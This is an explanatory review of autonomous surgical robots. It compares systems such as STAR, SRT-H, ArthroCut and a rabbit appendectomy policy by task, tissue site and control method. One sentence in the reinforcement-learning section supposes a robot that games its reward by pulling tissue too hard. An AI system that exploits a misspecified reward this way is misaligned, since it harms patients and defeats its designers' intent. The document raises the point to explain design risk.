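STAR's developers tested it on bowel outside the body (ex vivo) and in an anaesthetised pig (in vivo). Ficuciello and colleagues report that it outperformed expert surgeons on several measures of the join, whether the surgeons sewed by hand through keyholes or used a teleoperated robot. They also list three limitations: STAR needed the fluorescent dye, could not handle the tissue by itself, and was far too large for microsurgery.

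A later version of STAR, which its developers described in 2022, worked through keyhole incisions. They tried it in four pigs, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that a person only has to approve STAR's plan before the robot carries it out.

*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in the later animal tests STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, with 0.34 "hesitancies" per stitch. These figures are consistent if each misplaced stitch needed about one more attempt. At that rate, a join with 20 stitches would need about seven repeat attempts.

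STAR's finished joins could be more consistent than surgeons' even though a third of its first attempts missed, because the robot could correct a misplaced stitch before moving on. A robot that cuts tissue cannot correct a misplaced cut in the same way. The controlled experiment also used only four healthy pigs, whereas many of the bowels that surgeons have to sew are inflamed, scarred or swollen.

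### Vessels, airways and eyes

In a July 2026 review in *Science Advances*, Sungyun Yang and colleagues divide surgery into five domains: blood vessels, other passages such as the airways and gut, the abdomen, the eye, and bone. Some of these sites resemble neither the thigh bone nor loose bowel, and the review's account suggests that a site's predictability depends on more than how rigid or soft it is.

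| Site | Can a scan map it beforehand? | Does it stay put? | Does it keep its shape when touched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh bone | Yes, very accurately | Yes, if the team holds it still | Yes, apart from the part that the robot removes |
| Blood vessels | Yes, as a network of routes | Partly; they move with the heartbeat and breathing | Partly; a stiff wire can straighten a bend |
| Airways | Yes, as a branching tree | Partly; they move with breathing | The order of the branches does not change |
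| Colon | Only roughly | No | No |
| Retina | Yes, with high-resolution imaging | Until the patient moves the eye | No; its layers are thin and delicate |

Although blood vessels are soft, their walls keep an instrument on its path, and a computer can plan that path by tracing the arteries on a scan. A robot needs only a few movements, because doctors steer a wire or catheter (a thin flexible tube) by twisting, pushing and pulling it. Doctors also guide it mainly by live X-ray rather than by touch, so a robot can work from much the same information. For these reasons, Yang and colleagues think surgery inside vessels is already close to automation.

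To remove a clot from the brain, a doctor enters an artery, steers a catheter to the large arch above the heart and on into the skull, and extracts the clot. Yang and colleagues rate the steering as the hardest part for people and the best target for a robot, but they do not recommend automating the whole procedure. Entering the artery is the easiest part, and local staff could do it with modest training. The map is most useful during the steering. Most existing catheter robots are still teleoperated, and robotic clot removal is at an earlier stage than robotic treatment of the heart's arteries.

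The airways also form a map. Ion, Intuitive's robot for examining the lungs, can plot a route through the branches and display it to the doctor, who still makes most of the navigation decisions. The colon is a simpler tube with no branches, but it can deform so much during the procedure that the planned route stops matching it. Even in the lungs, the map is less helpful near the target, where the instrument has to line up precisely with moving tissue. It is least helpful when the target's location is unknown and the robot has to search the passage for disease, which requires interpreting what it finds as well as steering.

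In the abdomen, organs slide over each other and vary from patient to patient, and the robot relies mainly on the camera image. Yang and colleagues expect autonomy there to begin with tasks such as holding the camera steady or holding an organ out of the way.

The eye is unusual in being transparent, so surgeons and cameras can see most of the structures inside it directly. But these structures are extremely thin. One membrane that surgeons peel from the retina is 0.4 to 1.4 micrometres thick, a small fraction of the amplitude of the hand's natural tremor. Yang and colleagues want an autonomous eye robot to be precise to less than 10 micrometres and to keep its force errors well below 0.5 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a 50-milligram object.

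At this scale, even slow movement is a serious problem. Tissue drifting at 0.05 mm a second moves 10 micrometres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is the entire allowance. The abdominal tissue in the earlier example moved about 300 times as fast at its peak. Most eye patients are also sedated rather than fully anaesthetised, and may move without warning. Yang and colleagues therefore say the robot must be able to withdraw its instruments within 200 milliseconds.

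So far, the clinical evidence on robotic surgery inside the eye comes from robots under a surgeon's control. In the first randomised trial of robotic membrane peeling, robotic and manual surgery had comparable success and did not differ notably in damage to the retina. Peeling took 4 minutes 55 seconds with the robot and 1 minute 20 seconds by hand.

Microsurgery elsewhere in the body involves structures that are both small and soft. Surgeons use it to reattach severed fingers and to rebuild a breast with the patient's own tissue, working under magnification to join vessels that may be less than a millimetre wide. The vessels are wet and slippery and collapse when empty, so even holding two ends together is difficult. They also have no rigid surface for a robot to register to. Ficuciello and colleagues point out that a surgeon can take over from most autonomous robots if they fail, but some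 microsurgery is at or beyond the limit of what a human hand can do. The surgeon may then be able to stop the robot but not finish the job by hand.

### Two experiments from 2026

Two recent studies test the extremes of the where axis, although both used models and neither used tissue from a person or an animal.

In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that cuts bone for an artificial knee. They trained it on recordings of 21 complete knee replacements in patients and tested it on a bench, with a knee prosthesis and artificial bone. Each of the seven runs required six flat cuts. The tolerance was an average deviation of 1.5 mm from the planned surface.

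The system made 36 of the 42 cuts successfully, the 86% that Lu and colleagues report. Four kinds of cut succeeded in all seven runs, while the cut across the top of the shin bone and one of the angled cuts at the end of the thigh bone each succeeded in four. The 86% is the success rate for individual cuts, not whole operations, since at most four of the seven runs can have had all six cuts right.

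Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on angled cuts to movement of the rigid prosthesis where the robot removes very little material. They also tested the system with less information. A basic version had a success rate of 5%. Adding the earlier scan and plan raised this to 12%, adding live data from the cameras, trackers and robot instead raised it to 68%, and adding both raised it to 86%. ROBODOC had shown that a robot can mill bone from a stored plan if the registration is good. ArthroCut depended much more on live measurement, even though its target was bone-like and there was no blood or soft tissue in the way.

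The other experiment concerned kidney cancer. Surgeons often treat a small kidney tumour by removing it with a thin layer of healthy tissue, called the margin, and leaving the rest of the kidney. If they cut into the tumour, cancer cells may stay behind, and the surgeons may not know until a laboratory examines the specimen. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) had a robot perform this operation on models made of hydrogel, a water-based gel, and cast from four patients' scans. One arm carried a depth camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other lifted the tumour with a suction cup.

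The robot photographed the surface before each cut. Software trained on simulated operations then estimated where the hidden tumour and margin were, and the robot proposed a cut for a supervisor to approve. With a target margin of 6 mm, it removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. The supervisor had it make a new plan 20 times. Two operations needed no new plans and one needed eight. The suction cup lost its grip three times, and someone had to reattach it.

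Kilmer and colleagues also ran a version that treated the kidney more like bone. It took one picture at the start, made the first cut around the tumour, and then assumed that the tumour and margin would keep their shape and move rigidly with the suction cup. This version failed all four times, cutting into three tumours before the supervisor stopped the fourth operation because the instruments had come too close together. The tumour had lifted and deformed as soon as the suction came on, before the arm moved.

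This is unusually direct evidence that where in the body a robot works matters. Both versions had the same task and hardware, and the one that failed did so because it treated soft tissue as rigid. Kilmer and colleagues note that the rigid version would have succeeded with a large enough planned margin, but someone would have had to predict the right allowance for each patient. The robot's target was also fairly generous. A surgeon who operated on the same four models removed every tumour in under 4 minutes on average, compared with about 12 for the robot, and took out less than half as much of the kidney. The surgeon's closest cuts averaged 0.6 mm from the tumour, compared with 2.2 mm for the robot.

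### Bone beside a nerve

A robot drilling into a vertebra has almost ideal conditions for registration. The bone shows up clearly on a scan, a clamp can hold it, and its shape changes only where the drill removes material. But the spinal cord and its nerves may be a few millimetres from the drill. A 2 mm error could paralyse the patient, though it would hardly matter in the middle of the thigh bone.

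Predictable tissue makes an error less likely but no less harmful. The "where" axis, as Ficuciello and colleagues describe it, covers the likelihood of error much better than the harm. A description of the site therefore has to include what lies next to the target and whether the robot can sense it. In the vertebra, for example, registering the bone gives the robot no direct information about a nerve that has shifted since the scan.

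Yang and colleagues propose an operating table with a built-in scanner and several robotic arms, which would autonomously stabilise broken legs and pelvises soon after a serious accident. They think setting a fracture suits a robot because it is largely a matter of geometry. But moving a bone also pulls on the soft tissue attached to it, and they say the robot would have to limit how it handles the surrounding tissue and monitor blood flow and nerve function further down the limb.

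### The same organ inside and outside the body

An organ's place on the where axis also depends on whether it is inside a living body. A kidney on a bench is easier to operate on because it doesn't bleed or move with breathing. But it is a poor copy of a living kidney, because it collapses without the pressure of blood inside it. Kilmer and colleagues chose hydrogel partly for this reason, since a hydrogel model kept the shape of each patient's kidney and could include a tumour of realistic size.

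The robot moved its cutting needle at 2 mm a second, so the supervisor had about three seconds to react before the needle could cross the 6 mm margin. The model did not move with breathing. If a kidney moved like the tissue in the earlier example, it could travel 6 mm in about 0.4 seconds at its fastest. The supervisor would still have three seconds if the robot followed that motion perfectly, but almost no time if the robot lost track of it.

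Blood is another problem. In a small exploratory test, Kilmer and colleagues put fake blood on a partly cut model, and the spread in the software's estimates of the tumour's centre rose from 0.49 mm to 0.78 mm. Surgical instruments in the camera's view raised it to 1.85 mm. The fake blood only obscured the surface, but a patient would keep bleeding until someone stopped the blood flow, which the robot could not do.

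*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists other difficulties of operating on a living body: anatomy that varies between patients, organs with similar textures, and peristalsis, the waves of contraction that move food through the gut. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that autonomy will arrive later in the chest, because the great vessels are close to the lungs and everything moves with each breath.

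Success ex vivo can still be useful evidence. Yang and colleagues describe a robot that steers a needle from the airways to a small growth in the lung. It did better than people ex vivo and was accurate enough in vivo to be clinically relevant. The in vivo result is more modest, but it is better evidence of how the robot would perform in a patient.

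## How the robot achieves its autonomy

The how axis distinguishes robots that do the same task in the same organ by different means. One might follow a path that a surgeon approved the day before, while another imitates recordings of other surgeons. The method affects how much the supervisor can know about the robot's behaviour before it moves.

| Method | What fixes the robot's behaviour | What a supervisor can know in advance |
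|---|---|---|
| Virtual fixture | A boundary or path, and a setting for how strongly the robot resists | Where the boundary is, if a person drew it, and how strong the resistance will be |
| Stored plan | A tool path from before the operation, and its registration to the patient | The whole path |
| Sensor feedback with replanning | Engineers' rules, applied to live measurements | The rules and the order of the steps, but not the exact path |
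| Imitation learning | A neural network fitted to recordings of people doing the task | What the recordings covered and how the robot did in tests |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | A neural network fitted to a reward in simulated surgery | What the reward was and how the robot did in tests |
| Vision-language-action model | A large general-purpose network and a written instruction | The instruction and how the robot did in tests |

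Many systems combine these methods. A neural network may choose an instrument's movements while ordinary code controls whether its electric current can turn on, so classifying by method often works better for a robot's parts than for the whole robot.

### Virtual fixtures

With a virtual fixture, the surgeon still moves the instrument, but software changes how freely it moves in each direction. Ficuciello and colleagues distinguish guidance fixtures, which help the surgeon follow a path or surface, from forbidden-region fixtures, which keep the instrument out of an area. Acrobot and RIO, two bone-cutting robots, work this way.

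Suppose the surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument, and a sensor measures the force *f* of her push. A simple guidance fixture sets the instrument's velocity *v* to

*v* = *c*(*Pf* + *k*(*f* − *Pf*))

*P* projects the force *f* onto the permitted direction, so *Pf* is the part of the force along the guide and *f* − *Pf* is the rest. The constant *c* converts force into speed, and *k* sets what fraction of the rest also moves the instrument. At *k* = 0 the guide is rigid, and the instrument can move only along it. At *k* = 1 the two parts add up to *f*, so the guide has no effect.

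For example, suppose the surgeon pushes with a force of *f* = (3, 4) newtons when only the *x* direction is permitted, with *c* = 1 mm/s per newton and *k* = 0.2. Then *Pf* = (3, 0) and *f* − *Pf* = (0, 4), which gives *v* = (3, 0.8) mm/s. The instrument moves at about 15 degrees to the path, although the surgeon pushes at 53 degrees to it.

A soft guide like this one does not guarantee the instrument's position. If the surgeon kept up the same push for ten seconds, the instrument would travel 30 mm along the path but also drift 8 mm away from it. The formula does not correct this drift, because the velocity depends only on the force. To make the instrument return, a designer has to add a pull towards the path.

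For a forbidden region, *P* must depend on the instrument's position. Away from the boundary, it leaves the force unchanged. At the boundary, it removes any component of the force pointing into the region, but it must let outward forces through so that the surgeon can withdraw the instrument. When *k* = 0, the boundary acts as a wall that the instrument can slide along.

Some virtual fixtures use admittance control, in which the robot measures a force and produces a movement. Others use impedance control, in which it measures a movement and produces a force, such as resistance that the surgeon feels through the console.

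A surgeon who draws the boundary herself knows where it is and why she put it there, but a boundary drawn on a scan becomes inaccurate when the tissue moves. Ficuciello and colleagues describe research on robots that locate virtual fixtures like this in the body and correct them without human guidance, or learn from expert surgeons where to put them.

The formula can be the same for a learned boundary, but *P* then depends on a statistical estimate. If the estimate puts the boundary 2 mm too close to a nerve, the instrument will enter those 2 mm without resistance, and the surgeon may take this to mean she is still in safe tissue. If the boundary is 2 mm too far from the nerve, the robot will hold her back from tissue she meant to cut. Because she didn't draw the boundary herself, she can't rule out either error from memory, so she has to check a learned fixture more often than one she drew.

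### Stored plans and live replanning

With a stored plan, the supervisor knows more in advance about what the robot will do than with any other autonomous method. A surgeon using ROBODOC could inspect the planned cavity before the robot started milling, but she could not tell from the plan whether the registration was right or whether the bone would stay still.

With live replanning, engineers write the rules for making a plan, and the robot applies them to what its sensors measure. STAR, the bowel-sewing robot, is the main example. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes STAR's software as combining model-based planning with a hand-crafted state machine, a list of stages with rules for moving from one to the next.

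Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on STAR, later compared it to a car on a carefully mapped route. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) repeats his comparison and says the robot followed a rigid, predetermined plan. Yet STAR's software adjusted the stitches as the bowel moved. Both descriptions can be right, since the engineers fixed the order of the stages while the positions of the stitches depended on the tissue. A supervisor could therefore know what STAR would do next, but could only roughly predict where it would place the stitches.

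### Learning from recorded surgeons

In imitation learning, developers fit a control policy to recorded human demonstrations. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in an observation such as a camera picture and produces a movement. If the recordings contain *N* observations *o*ᵢ, each with the action *a*ᵢ that the person took, training adjusts the policy π to reduce its average error:

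(1/*N*) Σ |π(*o*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ|

The policy learns to find the bile duct and close a clip without hand-written rules for either task. Its behaviour comes from the recordings, the design of the network and the training procedure.

The main weakness of learning from expert demonstrations is that small errors can grow. A robot that drifts slightly off course sees a view that no expert's recording contains, so its next movement is less reliable and may take it further off. *SurgeCount* (2026), which trains a two-armed robot to count surgical sponges, found that expert demonstrations alone left each skill vulnerable to such errors. It therefore let the robot work until it began to fail, had an operator steer it back to a recoverable position, and added these rescues to the training data.

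Errors also add up over a long operation. If each of 17 steps had an independent 98% chance of success, the robot would complete the whole sequence only 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 71% of the time. It would do better if it could notice a failed step and try again.

### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues built a robot with this ability. SRT-H, short for Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy, runs on a da Vinci and performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal. Krieger, one of its developers, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot places three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cuts between the clips. The experiment did not include separating the gallbladder from the liver.

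SRT-H has two neural networks. Every three seconds, a planner examines the five latest pictures from the endoscope and produces three outputs:

- the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right

The second network, called the low-level policy, receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the next step if it is off. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and the robot's wrist cameras to produce about two seconds of movement.

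The training data came from about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders, recorded as short demonstrations of single steps. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 demonstrations, while the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives about 18,000. In some, the operators deliberately began with a missed grasp or a misaligned clip applier and then showed how to recover. Krieger told Science Friday that anticipating the robot's mistakes was probably the most complex part of the work.

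The robot then completed all 17 steps on each of eight ex vivo gallbladders that it had not trained on. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not otherwise intervene. According to ZME Science, the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. Each procedure took about five minutes, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* (2025).

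To compare the robot with one expert surgeon on the same tissue, the team altered the instruments so that they neither clipped nor cut. In this small comparison, the robot moved more smoothly and less overall than the surgeon but was about 41% slower. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene.

Eight successes in eight attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 100%. A robot with a 63% success rate would complete all eight attempts successfully in about one of every 40 such experiments (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025).

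The planner's accuracy was 97% for the next step, 95% for the correction flag and 70% for the corrective instruction. The planner can usually fix a bad correction because it makes a new decision three seconds later, but it cannot undo a cut in the wrong place.

Because the planner outputs each step in language, the supervisor can see which step it has chosen before the robot acts and can override it by voice. But an instruction to clip the left tube doesn't specify the instrument's path or the reason for choosing that tube.

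SRT-H also has practical limits, such as wrist cameras that are too bulky for keyhole surgery. *SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for robotic suturing, calls complete autonomous suturing an unsolved problem and describes SRT-H's tasks as requiring notably less dexterity. The developers' term for the robot's capability, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate than ZME Science's rating of level 4 autonomy.

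### Removing the appendix from live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul used a learned policy in living animals (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). They collected demonstrations by mounting small sensors on the ordinary hand-held instruments that surgeons use for keyhole surgery, whereas the SRT-H team had to operate a robot to collect theirs. The Seoul team trained its policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, totalling 135 minutes of recording.

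In most of these demonstrations, the surgeon only practised the cut, using the pedal without electric current. The surgeon divided each rabbit's appendix once, in the final recording, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations can show a real cut.

The team used a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. They ran it on two general-purpose robot arms and tested it on four other live rabbits. It completed the operation in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds from approaching the appendix to cutting it. In the fourth, a safeguard in the conventional arm controller stopped the robot at the handover, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. With only four animals, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

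The policy could request electric current for the cut, but the current came on only if the request passed five gates:

- The policy's signal was above a threshold.
- The policy had made two requests in a row.
- The jaw of the cutting instrument was closed.
- The system was armed.
- The operator's interlock allowed it.

The supervisor could not predict the exact moment of the cut from the policy, but she could know that a working gate would block the current while the jaw was open. In the logs, the jaw was closed in every sample taken during the 10.8 seconds of cutting, which is consistent with this.

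The surgeon also had to indicate which phase the operation was in: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, which is too short to identify the phase. Yee and colleagues had trained a second network to recognise the phase from the endoscope picture, but with the endoscope they used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four phases would.

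In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, the same kind of network had typically jumped to the final phase, the cut, within 11 seconds. The software could not return to an earlier phase, so it could not recover from the mistake. The surgeon chose the phase with a keypress and so decided when the robot should start to cut. Yee and colleagues call the result shared autonomy and do not claim full autonomy.

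### Holding the bowel for a surgeon

Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues had more success with automatic phase recognition, though on an easier task, in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (January 2026). The surgeon points an instrument at a piece of bowel. The robot grasps the bowel, waits for the surgeon to take the other end, pulls it straight and holds it taut.

The network has a separate part, called an expert, for each of five phases. A classifier estimates the probability of each phase, and the robot's movement is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by those probabilities. After 120 demonstrations on a model of the abdomen, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on that model. The basic network without the experts succeeded in 10.

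The robot then succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on pig bowel ex vivo, without further training. In two of the three failures, it had grasped two loops of bowel at once. The team also tried it in live pigs and showed two successful runs, but gave no success rate. Mazza and colleagues say the robot's poor depth perception clearly contributed to failed grasps in the live pigs.

Success on the model fell to 13 of 20 with dim light, partly hidden bowel, new grasping points and a slightly different camera angle. Phase recognition seems to work well when the images resemble the training data, but the rabbit study shows how badly it can perform when they don't.

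### Reinforcement learning in simulation

A robot can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward, which is a score for what happens at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the policy learns to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This takes a great many attempts, most of them bad at first, so researchers train surgical policies mainly in simulation.

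*Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes the method as appealing for surgery because it needs no explicit mathematical model of how tissue behaves. But the simulator used for training is itself such a model, so tissue still has to be modelled. The paper also describes a policy that learned to tension and cut simulated tissue. On real material, differences from the simulator sometimes led to entanglement and unwanted deformation.

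The supervisor can read the reward, but the reward describes only what the developer wanted. A robot rewarded for lifting tissue out of the camera's view, with no penalty for force, might learn to pull too hard.

Yonghao Long, Qi Dou and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reduced these problems by giving the learned policy a smaller role. Their 2025 system held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped vessels in a live animal. *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes its four parts. Visual parsing identifies what is in the camera image, and a perceptual regressor turns this into numerical estimates. The policy then selects an action, and a visual servoing controller uses the camera image to guide the movement.

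The policy learned in simulation, but the system did not have to learn everything there. Qi Dou says in CUHK's announcement that older automation often depended on extra sensors or predefined models. The three tasks also left relatively more room for error, because the robot was assisting and, as Yee and colleagues point out, did not apply electric current to the tissue.

Dividing a long task into steps can also help. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that the SurgicAI platform achieved more than 50% success on complete tasks by using a sequence of smaller policies, where single policies failed. This is progress for research, but the success rate is still far too low for a surgeon to rely on.

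### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers train it on large amounts of data from many tasks, and sometimes many robots, then fine-tune it for a specific task. They hope the broad training will make up for the shortage of surgical recordings.

So far, smaller specialised policies have often done better. Mazza and colleagues fine-tuned two such models on the same bowel demonstrations, and neither completed the task in any of 20 trials. One made erratic movements that they describe as dangerous to the tissue, and the other often started to pull before gripping the tissue. Mazza and colleagues attribute the failures to too little training data for models of this size. The larger model has 4 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 53 million in their own network. Yee and colleagues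 tried a model made for medical robots, and in simulation it never got as far as closing the robot's jaw on the tissue.

Despite these failures, *SurgeCount* uses a model of this kind for its individual skills. A separate language model chooses which skill to use, but only from a fixed library and in line with a written protocol. It cannot invent new skills or control the joints. A supervisor can therefore know every skill that the robot might attempt, even if she can't predict how well it will perform each one.

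A robot that follows written instructions can seem more predictable than it is, because it may carry out some instructions more reliably than others. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a single policy on six camera tasks in a model of the body, with ten trials of each. The policy succeeded in every trial of focusing on a target, returning to an overview and stopping. It succeeded in eight trials each of finding an instrument's tip and following it, but in only five of levelling the horizon.

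The robot may also be ignoring the instruction. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a study of robotic endoscopy, checks for this by running the model with correct instructions, unfamiliar wording, an empty instruction, and instructions that name the wrong region and target. If a model did equally well with the empty instruction, its actions would not depend on the words.

### Is learned behaviour always less predictable?

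Ficuciello and colleagues single out learning as a source of unpredictability, with good reason. An engineer can work out what a virtual fixture will do from its formula, but nobody can do that for a network with millions of parameters. A learned system can also fail because of a change that a surgeon would barely notice, such as the new endoscope in the rabbit study.

Before a learned policy moves anything, developers usually check it by comparing its output with human actions in recordings it has not seen. This check can mislead too. Yee and colleagues applied it to many versions of their policy and also ran each version 16 times in simulation. As they let training adjust more of the network that interprets the pictures, the policy matched the surgeons' actions better, but dangerous pushing of the instruments rose from 6% of runs to 69%. Among these versions, the one that best matched the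 recordings was the least safe.

Engineered control, however, is predictable only while its assumptions about the body hold. In the kidney experiment by Kilmer and colleagues, the unsuccessful version treated the tumour as rigid and followed simple, explicit rules. Its supervisor could have predicted where the needle would go, but not that the tumour would be somewhere else.

The rabbit study also gives some support for learning here, since its one failure came from the conventional controller. The team had set the robot to abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point. Under the learned policy, no instrument strayed more than 0.84 mm, and every breach of the limit that day happened while a person was steering the arms. The people and the policy were doing different work, so their results can't be compared fairly, but the study does show that a learned policy can behave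 consistently.

A controller that relies on learning can still be transparent. Ficuciello and colleagues describe researchers who recorded expert surgeons, split the recordings into parts and fitted a smooth path to them, which a surgeon could inspect like any other plan. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* uses learning to recognize the surgical scene and transparent logic to choose what to do. Its robot controlled the camera through complete operations in vivo, and the surgeon had a better view and less workload than with a human assistant.

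A supervisor can nearly always predict the robot's next movement better with engineered control than with a learned policy. A learned policy could make it easier to predict whether the task will succeed in soft tissue, because it can respond to changes that no engineer wrote a rule for. But predicting success depends on test results, of which there are very few. A robot would need about 370 successes in a row to put the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate at 99%, and that result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

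Laboratories are unlikely to operate on hundreds of animals to test each version of their software, so researchers are looking for ways to test policies in simulation. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) does this for gallbladder surgery, using an AI model that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. Reviewers count placement of the first surgical clip as a success only if the applier surrounds the duct, closes, leaves the clip in place and withdraws. They also check for impossible physics and mark a run as a failure if such errors affect the outcome.

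## Reading the three axes together, and objections to the scheme

A profile on the three axes describes a robot by its task, its site and its method. The table gives the profiles of five robots and their levels on the 2017 ladder.

| Robot | What | Where | How | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC | Mills the cavity for an artificial hip | A patient's thigh bone: rigid and held still | Stored plan, matched to the bone by registration | 2 |
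| Acrobot | Restrains the surgeon's hand as she cuts bone for an artificial knee | A patient's knee: rigid bone | Virtual fixture | 1 |
| STAR | Sews two ends of bowel together | Pig bowel, ex vivo and in vivo: soft, and moving when alive | Sensor feedback with replanning | 2 for sewing, 3 for planning |
| SRT-H | Clips and cuts the artery and duct of a gallbladder | Pig organs ex vivo: soft, without breathing or bleeding | Imitation learning, with a planner that corrects mistakes | 2, arguably higher |
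| Rabbit appendectomy system | Grasps, lifts and divides the appendix | Live rabbits: soft and moving | Imitation learning, with engineered gates on the electric current | 2 |

The levels for the first three robots follow Ficuciello and colleagues, who place virtual fixtures in general at level 1. Other authors assign some of these robots different levels. In *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021) claim level 3 for the keyhole version of STAR because its operator chooses among plans the robot generates.

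The levels for the two learned robots come from applying the ladder's definitions. In the rabbit experiments, the surgeon chose each phase and the robot carried it out, which is level 2. People gave SRT-H its task, but its planner chose every step. That is more autonomy than level 2, but it doesn't fit level 3, where a person selects or approves the strategy.

Four of the five robots are therefore at or near level 2, and they have little else in common. ROBODOC and STAR differ in site and method. STAR and SRT-H both work on soft tissue but differ in method. SRT-H and the rabbit system both learned by imitation, but only the rabbit system operated in a living body and applied electric current. Conversely, ROBODOC and Acrobot both cut bone but are at different levels, because the surgeon using Acrobot keeps hold of the instrument.

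No two robots in the table differ on only one axis, so it is hard to tell how much each axis matters. For example, Ficuciello and colleagues use ROBODOC and STAR to illustrate the where axis, but the two robots also differ in method, because STAR adapts to unexpected changes and ROBODOC does not adapt its plan. Part of the extra work they assign to STAR's supervisor is judging how well the robot adapts, and that work comes from STAR's method.

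### How the site and the method affect each other

Developers can use almost any method at a rigid site. ROBODOC follows a stored plan, Acrobot uses a virtual fixture, and ArthroCut, which Lu and colleagues tested on artificial bone, uses a learned policy. Soft tissue rules out a stored plan, and even continuous measurement may not be enough. *SurgAM* (2026), a paper on predicting which areas of tissue a robot can act on, argues that marker-tracking systems usually lack a deeper understanding of the tissue and so are vulnerable to unexpected deformation.

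Learned components also depend on the images they were trained on. Yee and colleagues measured this in simulation before they operated on live rabbits. When the simulator supplied the correct phase of the operation, their policy lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaw on the tissue without pushing dangerously in 13 of 16 runs. When a network trained on video of the human demonstrations supplied the phase, the policy succeeded in only 4 of 16. A network trained on the simulator's own images raised the count to 6. The policy and the simulated organs were the same in all three tests, so the drop came from errors in identifying the phase.

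The team also tested whether recordings from rabbit cadavers help a policy learn to operate on live rabbits. With a quarter of the live recordings, starting from the cadaver-trained policy reduced the average error on unseen recordings by about 14%. With half or all of the live recordings, it made almost no difference. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must train on live tissue, but their result supports the weaker conclusion that cadaver recordings add little once there are enough live ones. They do not report running the cadaver-trained policy in a live rabbit, and they changed both the cutting instrument and the motion sensors between the two sets of recordings.

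Learned systems sometimes still work in a new setting. Kim and colleagues report that SRT-H performed well when they used red dye to imitate blood, which was not in its training data. Researchers at CUHK moved a policy from a simulator to a live animal without retraining it. That policy acted on numerical estimates of what was in the picture, so the change from simulated to real tissue probably had the most effect on the software that made the estimates.

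To predict how a robot will behave, a supervisor therefore needs to know not only that it is "learned" and works on "soft tissue", but also which parts of the system depend on the camera and how closely the current images resemble the training images.

### Other schemes with several axes

Nagy and Haidegger also describe surgical robots on three axes, but they use numbers, with a level of autonomy from 0 to 5 and separate scores from 1 to 5 for the environment and the task. These two scores replaced an earlier scale of "clinical realism" that had mixed environment and task.

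| Score | Environment | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A training model with little likeness to the body | A simple exercise, such as moving pegs |
| 2 | A simple model of one or a few features, such as a silicone sheet for cutting | An exercise that needs some reasoning, such as moving pegs and swapping rings |
| 3 | A realistic but rigid site, such as bone | A simple surgical task, such as removing dead tissue |
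| 4 | A realistic soft site, such as an organ ex vivo | A task that needs an understanding of the scene, such as suturing |
| 5 | A realistic soft site that changes, such as a living body with all its movements | A task that needs anatomical and clinical knowledge and foresight, such as stopping sudden bleeding |

The environment scale orders the where axis, which Ficuciello and colleagues do not do, but applying it still takes judgment. SRT-H could be scored 4, because it worked ex vivo, which is the example given for that score. It could also be scored 5, because that definition includes changes in how the tissue is connected, and SRT-H cuts a duct in two.

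Neither scale covers the method of automation. STAR in a live pig would score 5 for environment and 4 for task at autonomy level 2, and the rabbit system could plausibly get the same scores. A supervisor couldn't tell from these scores that STAR follows rules written by engineers while a neural network controls the rabbit system.

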